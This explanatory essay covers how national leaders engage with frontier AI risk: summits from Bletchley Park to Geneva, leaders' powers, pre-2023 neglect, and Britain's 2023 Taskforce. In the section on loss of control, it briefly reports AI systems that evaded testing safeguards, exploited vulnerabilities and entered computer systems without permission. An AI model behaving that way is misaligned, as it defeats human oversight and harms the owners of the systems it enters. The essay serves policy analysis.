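# National leaders and frontier AI risk: personal engagement and international summits

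## Frontier AI, its risks and the powers of a national leader

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and those about to surpass them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are among the few companies that build such models, and most of their rivals are American or Chinese. The British government held the first international summit on the subject at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Presidents and prime ministers have met repeatedly since then to discuss what the models might do and who should oversee them. People disagree about how much of this work a national leader should do in person. Leaders delegate most technical subjects to ministers and officials. Personal engagement means that a leader keeps part of the work, spending time on it, making decisions and negotiating in person.

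The definition of frontier AI sets no fixed threshold, so what it covers changes as models improve. The British organisers of the 2023 summit used much the same idea. According to *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, by Michael Frank of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, they limited the summit to the safety of foundation models (broad tools that people can adapt to many uses) at the research frontier. A program that scores loan applications can do considerable harm and still fall outside that scope.

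### What could go wrong

Frontier AI risk is the risk of large-scale harm from these models. The harm can come from misuse, loss of control, or the disruption their abilities cause.

One example of misuse is a person who wants to start an epidemic, lacks the training to engineer a pathogen, and asks a model for the missing steps. According to CSIS, President Joe Biden took the biological danger seriously enough in his executive order of October 2023 to set a lower reporting threshold for models that work mainly with biological sequence data than for any others. It was unclear how much a model adds to an ordinary web search, and researchers at RAND, an American institute, were studying that at the time. Cyber attacks carried out with a model's help are also misuse. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, spoke of a surge in cyber attacks in early December 2026, according to The National's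 *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily stop or correct them. According to CSIS, delegates at Bletchley Park still regarded the systems of the day as "relatively easily controlled". Concern had grown less than three years later, in September 2026, when 22 political leaders endorsed a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". They cited systems that had recently got round testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and entered real-world computer systems without permission (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). Such incidents amount to full loss of control only if people then cannot readily stop the system.

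Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, has discussed the risk that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on computers by themselves, pose to a small country. According to Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“*, she believes that if an AI company's agent hacked a bank in Barbados, the company should pay, and that her government needs an emergency switch. She also wants the right to shut a system off to be a condition of buying it.

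Disruption, the loosest of these categories, includes job losses, election disinformation and the concentration of economic power in a few firms. Kamala Harris, then the US vice-president, argued during the Bletchley summit that when a faulty algorithm causes an old man to lose his health cover, that is existential for him. The harm she described is real but doesn't require a frontier model, and people who care most about such cases have often thought frontier AI too narrow a subject for a summit.

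### Who can decide

A national leader is a head of government, or a head of state with executive power. The president of the United States is both. In Britain the offices are separate. On 4 December 2026, King Charles III received executives from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon at Buckingham Palace to launch ten principles for AI. Khaleej Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) cites the Ditchley Foundation, which helped with the discussions, as saying that the principles do not prescribe a regulatory system. A ceremonial head of state like the king can bring people together and lend a subject dignity, but he acts on his ministers' advice and cannot order a company to do anything. Burnham, who also attended the reception, leads the government, which could propose a law or provide funding.

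A minister has real power, but only within one department. A regulator applies laws passed by a legislature, usually with some independence from politicians, and cannot widen its own remit to cover a new danger. An AI safety or security institute, a state body that tests advanced models and advises government on their risks, has expertise but often no power to give orders.

Some offices fit these categories badly. Switzerland's president chairs a cabinet of seven equals for a year. Finland's president shares foreign policy with the government and leaves most domestic matters to the prime minister. António Costa, who chairs the meetings of European Union leaders, and Ursula von der Leyen, who heads the European Commission, attend summits with national leaders but are not national leaders.

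What can a head of government do that the others cannot? Four powers usually rest there alone.

One of a national leader's powers is to settle disputes between departments. An industry ministry wants data centres and investment, a security ministry wants to restrict who may use the strongest models, and a foreign ministry has to consider allies. None of them can instruct the others. Officials can narrow the dispute, but if they can't end it, it goes to the leader, who has authority over all the departments.

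A head of government can also tell the finance ministry to fund a testing team immediately and tell other departments to lend staff. A minister who needs the team next month normally has to bid for it in the yearly budget round.

A head of government can also authorise emergency action. KSAT's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest and most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and that the company took them offline to comply. Anthropic thought the security concern behind the order did not justify it. The order shows what an executive can do at short notice, but KSAT attributes it to the administration, so it is unclear how far Donald Trump dealt with it himself.

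The last power is to commit the country in front of other leaders. Jonas Gahr Støre, Norway's prime minister, messaged Mark Carney, his Canadian counterpart, while gathering support for the September call. An ambassador would have had to ask the capital before answering such a request. Carney replied within ten minutes that Canada was in, Støre said, according to reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal.

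All four powers have limits that differ from country to country. Parliaments vote on budgets and ratify treaties, courts can strike down orders, and coalition partners have to agree. Carney could also answer quickly because the text was a declaration, which governments can endorse without being legally bound.

### Speaking, attending and deciding

News reports often fail to distinguish between three things a leader may do about AI: speak about it, attend a meeting on it, or make a decision about it. All three happened in one week in June 2026. On Friday 12 June, Anthropic took its models offline because of a US government decision. The following Wednesday, the leaders of the Group of Seven (G7), a club of large industrial democracies, attended a working lunch with AI executives at Évian in France. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, said that regulation had become imperative, according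 to Financial Express' *Inside G7 Summit's AI talks*. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere and was at the lunch, told reporters that the guests had discussed several proposals and that the consensus was "we need something", which is still some way from a decision.

Speaking is the easiest of these acts, and it has become very common. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, said that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI during the UN General Assembly's main week in 2026, up from three in 2017, according to HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. The figure shows how widely the subject has spread among leaders, but it counts only speeches.

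A useful test is what an official or company must do differently the next day. After the American order, Anthropic had to withdraw two models. After the September call, diplomats had a proposal to pursue for a possible UN institution that would set standards and convene governments when models cross capability thresholds. These thresholds are levels of ability, fixed in advance, at which extra safeguards or consultations are due. The signatories had decided their countries' positions, but they created no agency, named no thresholds and left the rest to negotiation.

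A speech also passes the test if it amounts to a decision. When Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would reject any globalist plan to control AI, he was also instructing American negotiators. A decision can pass the test without being wise. Macron welcomed the American recognition that frontier models can be dangerous but called the June order "strictly nationalist".

The dispute about leaders' involvement covers speaking, attending summits and making decisions, and decisions are the central issue. If a leader's speeches and travel never lead to an order, a budget, an appointment or an agreement that somebody carries out, ministers could have spoken and travelled instead.

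### How a summit works

The AI summit series, which began at Bletchley Park, relies on governments volunteering to host, and the next host usually comes forward at the current summit. In New Delhi in February 2026, the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, announced that Geneva would host the 2027 summit and the United Arab Emirates the 2028 one, as reported in Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026). His government had arranged the financing in January. In August it set the summit's strategic direction, put Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, in charge and planned to spend nearly 6 million francs on the organisation, according to ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The host also picks the themes. Geneva's are AI as a driver of prosperity for all, and its trustworthy, responsible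 and safe use, according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026).

The host's choice of whom to invite also shapes a summit's result. Britain invited nine countries to Bletchley Park, including China, that belonged to none of the main existing AI groupings. CSIS observes that after making that effort, the hosts could hardly let the meeting become an argument between rivals, and the discussion of cyber attacks focused only on non-state attackers. Most of the civil society groups that came for the event met separately at the British Library because the hosts had not invited them to Bletchley Park.

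A host can also bring in outside experts. Before EU leaders met in Dublin in November 2026, Costa wrote to them that AI now needed a first dedicated discussion at their level. The Indian Express' *EU leaders seek to tackle challenges at first ever AI summit* reported that he had Arthur Mensch, head of the French AI company Mistral, and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies modern AI, brief them there. InfoCom's *Η ΕΕ βάζει στο τραπέζι τη χρηματοδότηση ευρωπαϊκών μοντέλων AI* (2026) describes the leaders' preparatory note, which covered topics from Europe's dependence on foreign chips, cloud services and advanced models to the effect of AI on jobs.

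Officials called sherpas then negotiate the summit's text on their leaders' behalf before the leaders meet. The host circulates a draft, the sherpas send back changes, and they put brackets around any wording they cannot agree on. They try to leave very little for the leaders to argue over. But a sherpa can concede only what the leader would concede, so a sherpa whose leader has given the subject no thought has little room to negotiate.

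If the sherpas cannot agree on a point, the host can use other kinds of text. At the G7 summit in Alberta in June 2025, the leaders agreed separate statements on AI and several other matters instead of a joint communiqué. The United States wanted weaker language on Ukraine, so Canada planned to put the stronger wording into a chair's statement, which needs no consensus, according to Global News' *G7 leaders agree on AI adoption, critical minerals, but not Ukraine* (2025). Some hosts do not negotiate a text at all. The UN and Barbados planned no negotiated outcome for their summit in Bridgetown in November 2026, and Berliner Zeitung describes the closing text as a political appeal by the hosts. The phrase "the summit called for" therefore does not always mean that every participant agreed.

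The leaders' own session may last only a few hours, with prepared speeches, a lunch and perhaps a smaller meeting without advisers. Some leaders join by video. Macron's meeting on frontier AI risk on 9 November 2026 brought together about fifty people in Paris and online, including heads of government, company heads and researchers, according to NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026).

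The simplest way to follow up on leaders' promises is to set a date for discussing the subject again. EU leaders agreed in Dublin to return to AI on 5 February 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*. Macron's office announced that companies at his meeting had signed a common text, promising to disclose known risks and provide ways of interrupting their models, but its communiqué gave no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). No authority can enforce such voluntary commitments.

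### The meetings in order

| Meeting | Date | Place | Host |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit | 1–2 November 2023 | Bletchley Park | United Kingdom |
| AI Seoul Summit | 21–22 May 2024 | Seoul | South Korea, with the United Kingdom |
| AI Action Summit | 10–11 February 2025 | Paris | France, with India |
| G7 summit | 15–17 June 2025 | Alberta | Canada |
| AI Impact Summit | 16–21 February 2026 | New Delhi | India |
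| G7 summit | 15–17 June 2026 | Évian | France |
| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | July 2026 | Geneva | United Nations |
| General Assembly, main week | September 2026 | New York | United Nations |
| Meeting on frontier AI risk | 9 November 2026 | Paris and online | France |
| Informal meeting of EU leaders | 13 November 2026 | Dublin | European Council |
| Special Summit on AI Safety | 23 November 2026 | Bridgetown | Barbados and the United Nations |
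| Reception for the AI principles | 4 December 2026 | London | King Charles III |
| G20 summit (planned) | December 2026 | Florida | United States |
| Geneva AI Summit (planned) | 21–22 June 2027 | Geneva | Switzerland |

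## What leaders did about advanced AI before 2023, and why it was judged too little

Before 2023, presidents and prime ministers mostly talked about AI as a source of growth, jobs and national power. A few mentioned that people might lose control of it, usually in a sentence or two. Some researchers thought this was far too little, while others thought it was about right given how limited AI systems were then.

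### The record from 2016 to 2022

Barack Obama engaged with AI more than most leaders. In October 2016, three months before he left office, *Wired* published a conversation on AI between him and Joi Ito, the director of the MIT Media Lab. According to MIT News, it ranged from cybersecurity and self-driving cars to *Star Trek*. Obama was also asked about superintelligence, meaning a machine far more capable than any human. His answer appears in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that has long worried about such machines. Obama thought that general AI, a system that can match people at all kinds of mental tasks, was still a long way off, and he had told his national security team to worry more about near-term threats. He did see "some prudence" in choosing benchmarks that would show when general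 AI was getting close. If it took three decades or five to arrive, he said, later generations would see it coming and "figure it out".

The White House science office had reached much the same view. It held four workshops, one of them on safety and control, asked the public for comments, and published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* that October. In the report, the administration considered the catastrophic case and gave reasons for waiting. The report put general AI at least decades away and concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence should have "little impact on current policy". In December the White House published *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016), on AI's economic effects. Robohub's *White House releases reports focusing on opportunities and challenges of AI* (2016) remarked that officials had left most of the bigger questions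 to future legislators.

On 1 September 2017, Vladimir Putin told Russian schoolchildren that whoever leads in AI will become the ruler of the world. He was giving an open lesson for the start of the school year, which organisers expected more than a million pupils to watch online, according to the Kremlin's *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017). Meyer (2017), in *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*, and Associated Press' *Vladimir Putin says the leader in artificial intelligence 'will be the ruler'* (2017) also quote him on threats that are hard to predict, but he did not name them. A leader who sees AI as the way to rule the world has a reason to develop it quickly, whatever the threats.

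On 29 March 2018, at the Collège de France in Paris, Emmanuel Macron set out a national AI strategy with 1.5 billion euros of public money to spend by 2022. It aimed to catch up with the United States and China and to reverse a brain drain, according to Daily Sabah's *France to invest $1.85B into artificial intelligence research by 2022* (2018). Macron drew on a report by Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of parliament. According to Culture Trip's *Inside France's Plan to Become a Global Hub for Artificial Intelligence*, the report raised concerns about American and Chinese dominance of AI research and about workers losing their jobs. Besse, Garivier and colleagues (2018), in *Un bref aperçu du rapport Villani 2018*, list fears that AI was arousing at the time, including loss of privacy, opaque decisions, lost jobs and lost sovereignty, none of them about catastrophe.

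In a speech to the UN General Assembly in September 2019, British prime minister Boris Johnson joked about an AI catastrophe, asking whether AI would bring helpful robots to care for an ageing population or "pink-eyed terminators" to cull the human race. Most of the speech concerned surveillance and authoritarian states' use of technology.

In May 2019, 42 countries adopted the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. The following month, the leaders of the G20, a group of major economies, welcomed a version of them at Osaka. The principles ask for AI that is fair, transparent, accountable, and robust, secure and safe. That wording applies equally to a faulty medical program and to a model that could help someone build a weapon, and the principles are not binding. The Global Partnership on AI, which Macron and Justin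 Trudeau had proposed, began work in June 2020 with 15 founding members. Its expert groups worked on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work and commercialisation.

The British government's National AI Strategy of September 2021 included one sentence saying that the government took seriously the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", meaning general AI whose goals do not match people's. The rest of the document was mainly about making Britain an AI superpower. In the United States, Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in 2022, which required the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the federal emergency agency to coordinate an assessment of several threats, including AI (RAND, 2024). By the end of 2022, both countries had acknowledged catastrophic AI risk in official documents but had left it to people below the head of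 government.

### What the counts measure

The UN envoy Gill's count for the General Assembly's main week rose from 3 leaders in 2017 to 135 in 2026, which suggests a large change. The Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman, also gave a count when he closed the General Debate, the series of national speeches that fills most of that week. He said that 128 delegations had mentioned AI, compared with five delegations four years earlier, according to Shang's *第81届联合国大会一般性辩论闭幕* (2026). There were 194 statements, so about two-thirds mentioned AI. Anews' *60% of leaders mention AI at UN General Assembly speech* (2026) gives a preliminary official figure of over 60% and another tally of 122 countries.

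The counts are consistent on the scale of the change but less reliable in detail. Shang reports that only 113 heads of state and government spoke in the debate, so Gill's 135 "leaders" must include ministers or other representatives, unless he also counted people who spoke elsewhere that week. Rahman said that more delegations had raised AI than climate change. A day later his spokeswoman said that nearly three-quarters of participants, which would be about 145, had raised climate change. Both statements can be right only if they relied on different ways of counting mentions of climate change.

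A government also has to say very little to be counted as mentioning AI. *Understanding State Preferences With Text As Data* (2017) describes a collection of every UN General Debate speech from 1970 to 2014, which averaged 123 sentences. If speeches are still about that long, a single sentence on AI takes up less than 1% of one. A government that only asks for cheaper access to AI is counted too. The UN's own summary, quoted in the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), mentions equitable access alongside control and accountability. Running the same search for loss of control or AI-assisted weapons on the speeches from 2017, 2022 and 2026 would be a better guide to attention than either official figure.

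Still, there is little doubt that the starting point was low. Three speakers in 2017 and five in 2022 are tiny numbers however they are counted, and the Security Council did not meet on the risks of AI until 2023, according to The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN amid warnings*. UNN's *World leaders want to strengthen oversight of AI* (2026) notes that António Guterres had warned about AI in his first address to the Assembly as secretary-general, but few governments took up the warning.

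UN documents show the same lack of interest. For *Existential Risks to Humanity Should Concern International Policymakers*, Boyd and Wilson (2020) searched the UN Digital Library for discussion of existential risks, meaning dangers that threaten civilisation or human survival. They found 97 mentions, of which 67 (69%) concerned nuclear war. The other 30 covered all other dangers and existential risk in general. They judged this attention inadequate and urged member states to address AI, synthetic biology, geoengineering and supervolcanoes as they already addressed nuclear war and asteroids.

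Ninety-seven is a small number for so large a library, which supports the claim of neglect, but it does not show how much attention would have been adequate. Nuclear weapons would dominate such a count even if UN officials had thought carefully about every other risk, because the weapons had already destroyed two cities and states had been negotiating about them for decades.

### Who thought it too little, and by what standard

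Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, made the best-known case that the world was doing too little in *The Precipice* (2020). He put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in six, and the chance of one from AI with misaligned goals at one in ten, higher than for any other single cause. He argued that effort should be in proportion to the stakes, and observed that humanity spends more on ice cream each year than on making sure its own technologies do not destroy it. He had also raised these risks with senior politicians and civil servants. Many were deeply concerned but felt that the matter was "above my pay grade", which suggests that they were waiting for somebody higher up to take responsibility.

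Ord's standard depends on his probabilities, which he offered as rough personal judgements. Others ranked the dangers in the same order. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse*, a January 2022 paper, compared AI with solar flares, pandemics and supervolcanoes and judged that AI most likely posed the highest risk. It also judged AI the hardest of the four to predict, which is a reason to treat its ranking as tentative.

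The 2021 report *Future Proof*, which Ord wrote with Angus Mercer and Sophie Dannreuther for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, examined whether the British government had the people and offices to deal with extreme risks. It proposed a chief risk officer for the government, more technical expertise in the civil service and better tracking of progress in AI. Even readers who think Ord's one-in-ten estimate is wildly exaggerated can agree that someone in government should be following the field.

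In 2023 the complaint shifted to speed. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists in the world, were among the first to sign. The letter argued that unelected technology executives should not be making such decisions, and that nobody was planning for advanced AI with the care it required. It said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not pause quickly, but the laboratories did not pause.

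On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, another American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The statement included no call for a law, pause or summit, which helps to explain why people who agreed on little else could sign. The comparison set a standard for leaders' involvement, since they have long dealt with nuclear war personally and had recently spent two years on a pandemic.

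A year later, after the first AI summit, leaders were paying attention, but many of the same scientists still found the response too weak. Their criticism had shifted to what governments were able to do. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (*Science*, 2024), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues wrote that governments had taken promising first steps but lacked the institutions to prevent misuse and had barely begun to address autonomous systems. They estimated that only 1 to 3% of AI publications concerned safety, and called on the largest companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on it.

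### Why leaders paid so little attention

Short terms of office may have kept leaders' attention to AI risk low, but they can't explain why interest rose sharply in 2023, because terms did not get longer that year. A leader who spends money on a danger thirty years away will leave office before getting any credit for it, and Macron's AI budget ran to 2022, the year his first term ended. But Obama had no election left to fight when he spoke to *Wired*, and he still left the matter to later generations. Putin had been in power for most of two decades and saw AI as a route to dominance.

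The lack of anything to see explains the timing much better. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within weeks any politician could type a question and get a fluent answer. Earlier evidence complicates this explanation a little. MIRI's extracts show that in 2016 the White House had asked researchers how a government could tell that general AI was approaching. The researchers suggested three kinds of sign: one system handling broader and less structured tasks, a merging of separate AI methods, and progress on specific hurdles such as transfer learning, where a system applies what it learned on one problem to another. In 2020 OpenAI described GPT-3, a language model that could translate, do simple arithmetic and write articles after seeing only a few examples of each task. This was arguably a sign of the first and third kinds, but no president or prime minister seems to have responded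 to it, four years after Obama's interview. Specialists could already see the progress, but leaders reacted once they could see it for themselves.

Disagreement among experts may have made it hard for leaders to act on their advice. In 2016 many experts rejected the idea of superintelligence. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, told the White House that most AI researchers were sceptical about it. A group within the Association for Computing Machinery said that it was decades away and might never happen. The US Chamber of Commerce attributed fears of rogue AI to a misunderstanding of what AI is. But Andrew Critch of MIRI warned that powerful systems might find clever ways around the constraints people placed on them, and that machine learning researchers did not try to break their own systems enough, a common habit in computer security.

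The disagreement was narrower than it looks, however. The same AAAI submission said that research to make AI safer was urgently needed, and it treated loss of control as an engineering problem like those of other autonomous machines. The White House report cited a survey in which half of the AI researchers who answered thought human-level AI was at least 50% likely by 2040. That was only 24 years away, yet the report advised that the subject should hardly affect policy. In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* (2016), Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, guessed that officials had deliberately played the matter down to avoid alarming the public, though he was inferring their motive.

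Experts also continued to disagree after leaders stopped neglecting the risk. In 2023 an editorial in *Nature* said people should stop talking about AI doomsday when AI was already causing harm. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 paper that disputes the editorial, notes that the White House and Downing Street were nonetheless discussing existential risk from AI by then. The change was that leaders now heard the warning from the companies that made the systems, and it is hard to accuse those companies of misunderstanding them. The extinction statement is the clearest example, though it cannot have started the trend, because leaders had already met those companies earlier in May.

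A fourth explanation is that people who feared advanced AI were slow to ask governments for help. They might have worried that politicians would regulate badly or, once convinced that AI was powerful, race to build it. The 2016 submissions give this some support. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford proposed four research topics, including how to supervise systems that act on their own and how to ensure people can interrupt them. Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI suggested public funding for work on aligning AI with its users' values. Critch wanted better training for scientists. None of the three proposed regulation or a new agency in the extracts MIRI published. MIRI called the White House report "very promising", although the report had said that MIRI's central fear should have little effect on policy.

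It is clear what they asked for, but harder to establish why. Many people in 2016 wanted research simply because nobody knew what a good regulation would contain. Any reluctance faded well before leaders took an interest. The Future of Humanity Institute (2017) called for more international attention to existential risks because they cross borders and generations. Boyd and Wilson (2020) and *Future Proof* (2021) made similar appeals, but the response was still slight.

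### Was low attention reasonable at the time?

A leader's time is scarce, and the people who defended the low level of attention had a serious argument, which the White House report put most clearly. The report argued that the government should deal with the security, privacy and safety problems that AI already had, and fund longer-term research. Because this policy would be almost the same whether or not the fears about superintelligence were justified, the government did not need to decide who was right.

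Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, added that nobody had measured the risk, and that officials should not describe a speculative danger as a known one. The Association for Computing Machinery group described waves of exaggerated optimism and pessimism about AI, and feared that disappointment would lead to a backlash and less research.

There were also reasons to distrust the people who raised the alarm. Cremer and Kemp, who worked at two of the main institutes for the study of existential risk, criticised their own field in *Democratising Risk* (2021). They argued that its dominant approach defines existential risk as the loss of a vast amount of future value, and that this definition rests on ethical assumptions most people do not share. In a later version, they called the approach undemocratic because it suits elites who are adding to the risks. *Global existential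 risks* (2023), by the Canadian government foresight body Policy Horizons Canada, reported growing scepticism about the field's philosophy and the motives of some prominent supporters, while noting that technology billionaires had helped to keep it on the international agenda.

Cremer and Kemp wanted to separate the study of catastrophe from one group's values and to give the public more say in the policies that follow. They did not conclude that governments could ignore the risk of extinction. A prime minister who read them in 2021 would have had good reason to question Ord's ranking of dangers, but much less reason to do nothing about them.

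The White House argument also has a weakness. Fixing today's problems and funding research make sense whether or not the fears are right, but other preparations are useful mainly if they are. These take years, so they cannot wait until a worrying system appears. A state needs people who can test a dangerous model, officials who can interpret the results, and some understanding with rival governments about what to do next. Britain set up the first AI safety institute only in November 2023.

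In 2016 it was reasonable for Obama to leave general AI to a later generation if benchmarks would give plenty of warning. He suggested having such benchmarks, but somebody had to monitor them. Five years later, *Future Proof* was still asking the British government to track AI progress. In the United States, Congress ordered an assessment in 2022, which RAND published in 2024. According to Boyd and Wilson, it was the first comprehensive assessment of its kind required by the government. The case for leaders paying little attention is therefore good for 2016 but much weaker by 2020, when specialists had GPT-3 to report. Even then, most of the missing work was for officials, and a president or prime minister could have ordered it without giving it much personal time.

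## What personal engagement involves, with Britain in 2023 as the example

A leader who has told officials to prepare for dangerous AI models still has five kinds of work to do in person: taking briefings; organising the leader's own office; deciding on money, law or emergency powers; bargaining with other leaders and company heads; and rehearsing a crisis. Ministers can do a good part of each. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister from October 2022 to July 2024, did much of this work himself in 2023. His government's papers from that year also record what his ministers did, so they show roughly what his involvement added.

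### The five acts

Leaders need briefings mainly so that they can question the advice they get. Company heads know the most about their unreleased models, but they stand to gain or lose from what governments do. Academic scientists and intelligence officers usually have less at stake but also less access to the models. To get independent advice about an unreleased model, a leader needs people inside government who can test it. Briefings also go out of date within months because the models improve quickly. A minister could attend the briefings and send the leader a page of conclusions, which is enough for most purposes. The page is less useful when two ministers disagree about what it means, or when another leader raises something it left out.

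Organising the office means deciding who tells the leader about AI and who may interrupt with urgent news. A leader can appoint an adviser or have a team of specialists report directly, and can lend that team someone from the private office, the small staff who manage a leader's papers and diary. Ministers can hire experts too. When Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, arrived in June 2023 to run the British government's new AI taskforce, the science and technology department employed just one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, had recruited him, according to the Frontier AI Taskforce's first progress report (2023). Hogarth wrote that Rajkumar had influenced many of the government's efforts on AI safety. A single appointment by a minister can therefore matter a good deal, though a minister's adviser is not entitled to the prime minister's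 time.

How much a minister can decide alone depends on the decision. Ministers can move money within their departments and draft bills, but they need the Cabinet's agreement for a new law. Emergency powers may belong to the leader personally. When Joe Biden issued his executive order on AI in October 2023, he told Congress that he was acting under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, according to the White House's *House Document 118-75* (2023). That act gives its powers to the president, so his commerce secretary could not have used them without him.

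A leader can bargain with things outside the AI portfolio, such as trade terms. Ministers can handle much of the other work. In 2023, according to the UK government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, the technology secretary held a round table with senior people in AI, and the foreign secretary was preparing to convene the UN Security Council's first briefing on the subject. Ministers can also extend a deal to more companies once a leader has obtained the first signatures, as happened in the United States that September.

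In a rehearsal, the leader and senior officials act out an emergency, such as a cyber attack by an AI system that its developer cannot stop. They find out who has the legal power to order a shutdown, how long the technical evidence takes to arrive, and which foreign government to ring first. Allied governments could also practise losing access to a model overnight, since an American order in June 2026 led Anthropic to take two models offline. A minister can run a rehearsal and play the leader's part, but then the leader gets no practice, and the hardest decisions in a real emergency would probably fall to the leader.

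### Sunak's preparations, April to November 2023

Sunak's government began with a plan that was mostly about using AI. On 24 April 2023 it announced an initial £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, modelled on the body that had secured Britain's Covid-19 vaccines. According to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, the money would be spent on AI infrastructure and on buying AI for public services, with the first pilots due within six months. The Taskforce's job included safety, but the plan emphasised wide adoption and "sovereign" capability, meaning that Britain should not depend on others for the technology. The Taskforce would report directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. Matt Clifford, who chaired a government research agency, advised them both until they found a chair for the Taskforce.

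On 24 May Sunak and Chloe Smith, then technology secretary, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to their joint statement, *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (UK government, 2023), they discussed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats", a phrase that was unusual for a prime minister's office to publish. Six days later, all three company heads signed the public statement on extinction. At the meeting, however, the companies only agreed to work closely with the Taskforce and talked about voluntary measures they were considering. Smith could probably have obtained that much without Sunak.

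The summit was a bigger step. Sunak announced it on 7 June, the day before he saw Biden at the White House, having already raised AI with the other G7 leaders at Hiroshima in May. Besides a promise from Biden to send someone, he hoped for a global regulator based in Britain and an international research centre like CERN, according to ITV News' *UK to host first global summit on AI safety, Rishi Sunak announces* (2023). He got neither, but Morningstar's *UK PM Sunak talks Ukraine with Biden, seeks to boost post-Brexit UK* reported that he told broadcasters in Washington he was delighted to have American support for the summit. This support mattered because most of the leading AI companies were American and would have found it easier to ignore a purely British event.

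On 18 June the UK government named Hogarth as the Taskforce's chair. Under the terms in its announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, he reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, and had delegated authority to make decisions without referring each one upwards. He also agreed to sell his holdings in companies that built foundation models or tools for making them safe. By then the leading companies had made a voluntary commitment to give the Taskforce early or priority access to their models. This was probably the most valuable thing Britain got from them that year, since a state that cannot test a model before its release has to rely on what the developer says about it.

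The Taskforce's purpose was also changing. The June announcement put safety research first for the coming months. In September Hogarth described the mission Sunak had given him as building a team to evaluate risk at the frontier of AI, and the government renamed his group the Frontier AI Taskforce. None of these documents identifies who changed the emphasis, but it changed in the same weeks that Sunak was meeting company heads and planning a summit on safety, so his interest is the most likely reason.

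Hogarth reported directly to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and could take problems to him, but he could not spend money outside the science and technology department's rules. The Taskforce was functionally part of that department. The department's permanent secretary, its most senior civil servant, answered for the Taskforce's spending, the Treasury's usual controls applied, and the department's ministers answered to Parliament. That seems a sensible arrangement for a new body with £100 million, and it also meant that the Taskforce could go on working if a prime minister lost interest.

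Sunak also released Ollie Ilott, who had led the domestic side of the prime minister's private office, to become the Taskforce's director. Ilott had run the Cabinet Office's Covid strategy team in the first year of the pandemic, and Hogarth valued him as a recruiter and organiser. A technology secretary would have had to ask Sunak to release him. Clifford became vice-chair of the advisory board while also serving as one of Sunak's representatives for the summit. The board included Yoshua Bengio and Anne Keast-Butler, the director of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ.

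The Frontier AI Taskforce measured its growth in years of experience. By September its researchers had more than 50 years of frontier AI work between them, compared with Rajkumar's three. By the end of October they had 150, according to Hogarth's second report (2023). This measure is odd because fifty beginners with a year each would score as high as ten people with five years each. Headcount is easier to interpret. The Taskforce later became the AI Safety Institute, which reported more than 30 technical researchers in the spring of 2024. That is fast growth for a government team competing with companies that pay far more.

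In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, given at the Royal Society in London on 26 October, Sunak (2023) said that AI could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons and that, in the most unlikely but extreme cases, people might lose control of it completely. He told his audience not to lose sleep over this and acknowledged that some experts thought it would never happen. He argued for acting because the companies developing AI were the only ones testing their models, and they were also competing to build the best ones quickly. He ruled out early regulation, partly on principle and partly because he thought nobody understood the technology well enough to write good laws for it. Instead, he announced a state institute to test models and proposed an international panel of experts. He also defended his invitation to China.

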